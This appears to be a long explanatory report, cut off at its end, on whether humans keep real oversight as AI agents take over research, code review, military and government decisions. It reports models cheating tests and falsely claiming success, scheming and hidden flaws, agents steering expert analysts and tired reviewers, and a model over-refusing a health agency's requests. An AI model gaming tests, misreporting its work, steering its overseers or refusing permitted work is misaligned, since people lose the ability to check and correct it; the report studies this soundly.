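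The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or making a program run. Experts can reasonably disagree about the answer to a fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people can recognise a good answer. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, so extra reviewers would tend to make the same mistake.

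Alignment research has many tasks whose results are hard to check. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. But releasing a very powerful model to find out whether it is safe could be disastrous, so alignment researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from them. This suggests that AI agents may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, in which case automating both would leave alignment research further behind.

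People make undetected mistakes as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to find:

- Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would give the test away to the model taking it.
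- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.
- A solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors today because a program either works or doesn't. An exaggerated claim about what an experiment implies would be much harder to catch.

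Papers that are good individually could also lead to a bad overall assessment. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming.

- If the ten results are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.
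- If all ten depend on the same assumption and the last nine add nothing new, the odds are only 2 to 1. The chance of scheming is still about 33%.

A reviewer could find no mistakes in any of the ten papers and still misjudge the danger by a factor of more than 300. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they had the same training. Most sciences eventually correct such errors when later experiments fail, but in alignment the failed experiment might be a catastrophe.

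Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for this kind of work. Developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over. To know whether the skill had carried over, they would need either a way to check the harder work or a theory of how AI skills generalise, an approach the paper credits to Carlsmith. Developers could also break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, for example by having two AI systems debate the point. But the smaller judgements may still be hard, and nobody has a good way to recombine them when the evidence overlaps.

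A defender of automation could accept all of this and still favour it, because the realistic alternative may be a small number of human researchers falling further behind. That argument is strong if capabilities will advance at full speed whatever happens, but much weaker if developers can slow down and give people longer to check the agents' work. Pachocki himself favours slowing down, through voluntary steps and binding rules. The evidence so far supports giving agents alignment tasks with measurable results, while people continue to decide what to measure and what the results mean. The April experiment divided the work roughly this way.

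### Reviewers that catch what people miss

Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so someone who cares about safety has good reason to want such a reviewer.

The finding is much stronger evidence for adding a machine to human review than for replacing people. Suppose a team's code contains 100 serious bugs, and engineers catch 90 of them. An automated reviewer that finds about a third of the remaining ten raises the total to 93. But a study of only the ten bugs that people missed cannot show how many of the other 90 the machine would find. If it also caught only a third of those, a team that replaced its engineers with the machine would miss 67 bugs instead of ten.

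The figure is also hard to interpret without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. The result may not hold for newer code, because Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and a Claude reviewer may share the author's blind spots. The study also tested accidental bugs, whereas a misaligned agent that wanted to hide a flaw could choose a kind that it knew the reviewer tended to miss.

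### Staying so that nobody worse takes the job

Worried employees can apply the careful-developer argument to themselves, reasoning that if they leave, the company will hire replacements who may worry less. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, rejected this reasoning when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible.

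Coxon thought that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make decisions of this kind alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the safety work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

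Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks attributed the companies' decision to keep building to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These replies are good evidence that people can sincerely fear the technology and still work on it, though not that they are right to stay.

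The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled by the replies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes mainly from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safeguards. He thinks companies could stop building such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. The claim about revenue seems too optimistic, since long-running agents now do much of the companies' own research. But Newport and Amodei agree that the danger depends on what developers choose to build, which makes it harder to excuse a particular choice by pointing to the general risk from AI.

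In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written before Coxon resigned, Carlsmith gives a more detailed account of why a worried person might join. He wanted to help design Claude's character and to see for himself how developers work. He thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like. He does not consider that question decisive, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also takes seriously the objections that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about AI safety, that working there could distort his views or make him less willing to speak, and that his name might lead outsiders to trust the company too much.

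The argument about replacement is stronger for some jobs than for others. If a careful safety researcher leaves and a careless one takes over, the safety work gets worse. It matters less who fills a job making models more capable, because a worried engineer and an unworried one may produce much the same improvement. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so his staying would have protected people mainly if he had used his position to object to something dangerous. And if a researcher is so easy to replace that leaving would achieve nothing, they may also be overestimating how much good they do by staying.

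Leaving can have effects that hiring a replacement does not undo. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, and it led Hubinger and Marks to state their own fears in public. Departures also matter more in groups. A company can replace one researcher who resigns from a team of 500, but it may lose months if 200 resign together. Each of the 200 could correctly think that leaving alone would change little, much as each developer thinks about pausing alone.

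People who stay can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). If someone stays to keep a company careful, deciding early what would make them leave helps. Carlsmith wrote that he would treat losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to leave, and would arrange his finances so he could afford to. Without such a limit, a person could accept one reduction in oversight after another, each time reasoning that a replacement might have accepted it sooner.

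## Why do governments go along with it?

A government could require every AI developer to keep people in charge of the same decisions. Keeping human review would then no longer put a developer at a disadvantage to domestic rivals, which would remove much of the pressure to drop it. Governments already do this in aviation, where every airline has to inspect its planes, so no airline falls behind by doing it.

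The American government has mostly declined to require human oversight of AI. Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled an order from President Biden that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that Trump saw the requirement as a threat to innovation and to America's lead over China. The requirement gave officials some information about what the companies were building, though it did not put a person in charge of the systems.

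### The fear of falling behind China

A lead in AI might grow over time, because the country with the best AI would also have the best tools for AI research. In most other technologies, a lead shrinks as competitors learn to copy the leader. Suppose America is a year ahead of China, its AI doubles the speed of its research, and China's older AI makes Chinese research one and a half times as fast. After a year, America has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and China has made one and a half, so the gap grows to a year and a half. But if Chinese labs can copy enough to match America's speed, the gap stays at one year.

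Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a version of this argument. The company expects more computing power to lead to better algorithms, and better models to help build their successors, so an early advantage would compound. It wants stricter export controls on AI chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks these measures could let America and its allies "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects Chinese labs to be only a few months behind in 2028 without them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal because it would hold back its Chinese competitors.

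Anthropic expects a continuing contest, rejects the idea of a finish line, and does not claim that the lead would be permanent. Amodei makes more alarming claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worries that AI could make autocratic repression permanent, and writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Officials who believe this will be reluctant to spend even a few months on human review.

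How much a rule would reduce a country's lead in AI depends on how much it slows development. If America is six months ahead and human review slows its developers by 10%, it loses about 1.2 months of its lead each year, and China catches up in five years. If review halves their speed, China catches up in one year. Any delay would set America back more than this if its lead compounds. Even so, rivalry with China is a much better argument against rules that slow development a lot than against rules that slow it only a little, and people often use it against both.

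Anthropic itself warns that in a close race governments might avoid safety policies for fear of falling behind. It concludes that democracies need a large lead to have time to be careful. The 2013 race model supports this up to a point, since a larger lead lets the leader in that model be more careful. But several companies share America's lead. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all two years ahead of China, they would still be close to one another, and each would have the same reason to hurry. Only a common rule could get them all to use the national lead to be careful, and fear of China makes such a rule harder to pass.

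ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, attacks the paper's assumptions. Ding's joke that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away" is less convincing in a year when AI agents solved famous mathematical problems and took over most of the coding at Anthropic. His objection about how quickly countries can use new technology is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies.

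If Ding is right, a government that spends three months checking a model loses little, because its armed forces will need years to absorb the model anyway. One reader replied that Ding barely considers whether AI might rapidly improve itself. Software can also spread through computers that armies already own, whereas electrification needed new equipment everywhere. Ding's history is therefore good evidence that armed forces will need more than "weeks" to absorb AI, but weaker evidence that AI will take as long as electricity did.

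### What China says it wants

Official Chinese documents combine ambitious targets for AI with commitments to human control. In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published an AI development plan that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines aim for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, calls for AI always to remain under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American export controls.

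In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China supported limits on lethal autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

American officials have reasons to doubt China's promises of human control. According to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to overtake the American military, and China's military already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt the United States, which also promises human control while ordering faster adoption of AI. Even if the two countries face only a trust dilemma, promises that neither side can check will do little to prevent a race.

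### The military case for speed

In battle, waiting for a person to approve each shot can mean losing. Suppose 30 drones attack a warship whose guns have 60 seconds to shoot them down. If an officer needs five seconds to check and approve each target, the ship can fire at 12 drones and the other 18 get through. An automatic system that needs two seconds per target can fire at all 30. Even if it misses a tenth of them, only three get through.

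The officer could still check that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby and then decide whether to switch the automatic system on, so one decision would replace 30. Navies have used automatic defences this way for decades. This keeps some human oversight as long as the officer understands the situation and can switch the system off.

American policy already allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve every shot. The main rule, the 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate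 Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change how America uses AI in war.

NSPM-11 also requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from governance to speed. Trump accused America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In the memorandum, this accusation is part of the case for moving faster, though it could also support more oversight at home.

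The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is very close to human oversight. Commanders also remain accountable for how their units use AI. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service". A more practical problem is that the memorandum does not specify what a commander should do when controllability and speed conflict.

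There are good military reasons to keep people in these decisions. An AI system may mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and if every unit runs the same model, every unit may make the same mistake. Two automatic systems could respond to each other so quickly that a false alarm becomes a battle before any leader hears of it. Both sides would be safer if they slowed down, but neither would want to do so alone.

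Amodei adds a political reason. A fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers could refuse. He accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. He would ban their use at home, and suggests that a court or legal panel could control an "off switch".

The need for speed is a very strong reason to reduce human oversight when a ship is under attack. It is a much weaker reason when choosing next week's targets, because a person has time to review them, and it is almost irrelevant to domestic surveillance. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon demanded a single rule for all three.

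### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

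In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with Americans' data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

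On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The company's formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in March.

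The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. He later explained that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

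Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon can test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

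In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found no retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

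The courts disagreed about the government's motives and differed in how willing they were to question a defence secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao asked at a hearing in May whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all. The September ruling is therefore better evidence of how much freedom the Pentagon has than of how dangerous Claude is.

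The strength of the government's argument depends on how a supplier can influence a model. A remote off switch would be a serious military risk, but Anthropic didn't have one. A contract can forbid a use, but it can't stop a missile in flight. A model can, however, learn to refuse requests through its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A refusal like that in combat could get people killed. But every developer trains its models, so this risk is a reason to test all of them and keep a second supplier. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

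Hegseth also had a reasonable democratic argument that elected leaders and the officers under them, not company executives, should decide how a country fights. It would be strange for an army to have to call a supplier for permission during an operation. But refusing to sell a product for two purposes is different from commanding troops, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The broader bans went well beyond choosing another supplier, and other AI companies could see what might happen to them if they refused.

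In NSPM-11, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the US government will not accept suppliers that keep their own red lines in national security contracts.

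### Economic exposure and lobbying

America's economy now depends heavily on AI companies doing well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, and that a record third of American wealth "rides on those same equities". These figures cannot both describe AI-linked shares, because the whole market would then make up about 83% of American wealth, leaving far too little for homes and everything else Americans own. The third probably refers to all shares, in which case AI-linked shares make up about 13% of American wealth. If their price halved, the market would fall by 20% and Americans would lose nearly 7% of their wealth, which would still be enough to frighten any government.

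Governments also benefit in ways that do not depend on whether AI turns out to be safe. Spending on data centres counts towards economic growth as soon as companies build them, and rising share prices bring in tax when investors sell. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the tax revenue to support people who lose their jobs to AI. A government that relied on this revenue would need AI to keep growing, partly to support the workers AI had displaced.

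The same exposure is also a reason for caution, since a serious AI accident would lower the price of those shares too. But politicians have more reason to worry about a strict new rule, which could lower share prices this week, than about an accident, which may never happen or may happen under the next president.

There is better evidence that the industry influenced policy directly. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on testing frontier models on 21 May 2026, but he postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed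 on 2 June allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

These reports show that the industry pressed for less review and got part of what it wanted, but not which argument persuaded Trump. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the withdrawal of the earlier draft to concerns that it could make America less competitive. Fear of a fall in share prices plausibly mattered too, but that is an inference from the government's incentives.

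### How the government tightened its own control

The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

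Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Access returned on 1 July.

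OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials approved. Commentators on the left and right concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this case from the left, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the government finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret, and that Protect Democracy is suing for information about it.

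Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that these restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, so it does little about Chinese ones. The administration still withdrew two of the country's best models, so staying ahead of China was not its only concern.

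Officials may have wanted to make the decisions themselves, which would explain both the Pentagon dispute and the withdrawal. The government fought Anthropic's limits on military use and imposed its own limits on the company's models with little explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal continued the feud with Anthropic. The feud may have contributed, but the restrictions on OpenAI suggest that the government had broader reasons. Officials may also have been sincerely alarmed by what the models could do, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

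China's government also keeps control for itself while promoting rapid adoption. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

Government control over AI companies is a poor substitute for human oversight of AI. The June order concerns a finished model's ability to hack other people's computers. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. A developer could hand all its research to AI agents, stop reading what they did, and still comply with the order. Officials could withdraw the resulting model, but a test of its hacking abilities would not show whether it was misaligned.

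Greater government control can even remove a safeguard. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has sold to the military is misaligned. The developer may understand the problem better than anyone, but under NSPM-11 it should have no power to switch the model off without approval. It would have to persuade officers to act when they rely on the model every day and may never have seen it fail.

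## Can a person who stays in the process still say no?

A person can sign every decision without controlling it, because control depends largely on how much the person knows about the decision. Yet companies that hand work to AI agents often reassure the public that a person still approves the important steps. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about experts who work with agents as "they still make the decisions that matter".

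*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A superior can overrule a subordinate at any time, but has a reason to do so only if they know of a better option. If the superior has not studied the options, choosing without advice is risky because some may be terrible. The superior then usually does best to accept the advice of a subordinate who has studied them and wants roughly the same things. In that case the subordinate has real authority, although the superior still has formal authority.

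A simplified version of their model shows why a busy superior may let this happen. Suppose an AI agent writes plans and a manager approves them. A plan is worth 100 if she studies it and corrects any mistakes. If she approves it unread, it is worth 100q on average, so q measures how well the agent serves her. Studying a share E of the plans costs her 50E² per plan, because each extra hour comes out of something more urgent. Her average gain per plan is

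100E + 100q(1 − E) − 50E²,

which is highest when E = 1 − q.

If q is 0.5, the manager studies half the plans. If the agent improves until q is 0.95, she studies one in twenty, and her average gain rises from 62.5 to about 95. She still signs every plan, and she would be worse off if she went back to studying half. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority. AI agents create a lot of both, because they produce more than busy staff have time to read.

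The manager's reasoning depends on knowing q, which she learns mostly by studying plans. If she approves ten plans a day, she now reads one every other day, so she could take months to notice that the agent had become worse at some unusual kind of task. She may also stop understanding what she approves. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

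### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) is the most direct test of how much real authority experts keep. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, received data from a fictional farming cooperative where about 40% of members had signed up for an advice service. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

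The participants had to make four choices on the way:

- They could measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences.
- They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

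Both options in each choice were defensible, and the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the answer. For every participant, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent argued for that option as strongly as it honestly could. The researchers told it not to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and let it abandon the option if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

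In the trial, a coin flip decided which of two options each participant's agent favoured. If the agents had no influence, participants would have chosen the favoured option half the time, but they chose it 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices (95% confidence interval 60% to 83%). The other 28% presumably split evenly between the two options, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

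Stating an opinion first gave people only limited protection. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that participants stated a preference before the agent did in 38 cases. They switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, but gave way when the agent argued for changing two of the choices. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest effect.

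Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Leaving the agent out was not necessarily a failing, because the survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a good argument answers that question whoever made it. But experts can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, who admitted it, largely denied it.

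The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it was against, a gap that chance could explain. By then, the estimate had mostly determined what participants would recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. If a company reserved only the last step for a person, the earlier steps would therefore already have largely determined that person's decision.

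The trial is much weaker evidence about whether people would refuse a bad plan. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by following the agent, and the manager in the example would have done the same. Participants also had little reason to argue on behalf of an imaginary cooperative in an unfamiliar field. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

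The researchers also told the agents to take sides. When they gave an agent no instructions about which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who each consulted the same model could easily agree and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

There is some evidence that people also follow AI towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers on decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers were secretly instructed to promote an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three quarters of the people they misled still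 called them helpful. The participants were ordinary consumers, so trained reviewers might do better.

### What reviewers check instead of the work

Reviewers who cannot check everything look for signs that the work is sound. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research on how people oversee agents. In that research, experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

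These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work. But an engineer who approves a plan to "remove unused guest records" has not seen which records the agent will count as unused. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests may overlook the same case in both.

People also tend to like systems that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did, and users preferred these models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. People may therefore be least likely to question the agents they most enjoy working with. Agents that constantly ask for permission cause a different problem, approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "yes" but stop reading what they are approving.

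Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, its agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The prediction is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that does not measure the effect in a real product.

Most everyday use of AI looks much less worrying. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and found no meaningful potential for disempowerment in the vast majority. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. However, few everyday chatbot users are responsible for stopping the AI, so this finding is only weak evidence about people who supervise agents at work.

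### Losing the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, points out that automation leaves people to step in when the machine fails but takes away the practice that would prepare them for it. An engineer who has spent two years reading an agent's code without writing any may struggle to see what is wrong with a difficult piece of it, and by then nobody else on the team may be able to either.

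The best measurement of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. It compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop is striking because the doctors were all experienced, but the study was observational, and differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

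The evidence from programming is about people learning a skill, not experts losing one. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used the AI for explanations instead of delegating the work to it. Asking for explanations may protect understanding, or the people who asked may already have been more curious. Either way, the result adds to Hochstein's worry that the industry will run short of senior engineers.

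Skilled reviewers can also do worse with help than without it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the most skilled readers are the ones a hospital would most want to rely on.

### Why companies keep a reviewer who rarely refuses

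A reviewer with little real authority can still be useful to a company. The law may require one, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and customers find human review reassuring. Organisations also treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, but KIberblick notes that the coin-flip trial makes this evidence less reliable. A reviewer with 240 approvals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. That may satisfy a rule that a person must approve every change, but a reviewer can rarely understand a change in that time.

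The reviewer, as the nominal overseer, can also be blamed for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Vasquez neglected her duty, but most people would find it hard to perform for hours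 at a time.

The risk of blame can strengthen oversight. A reviewer who might lose their career over a bad approval has a good reason to say no, and a company may find it hard to overrule them. But this works only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to tell good work from bad. Otherwise they can protect themselves only by refusing nearly everything, which their employer won't tolerate for long.

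Many people who are now reviewers in name only could probably review the work properly when they started. A company may appoint someone who can read all of an agent's work, then run fifty more agents without adding another reviewer. Keeping the role is still useful, because the reviewer may notice an obvious disaster and the company can give them more time later. The danger is that everyone else will keep relying on the reviewer as if one person could still read everything.

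### When people do catch mistakes

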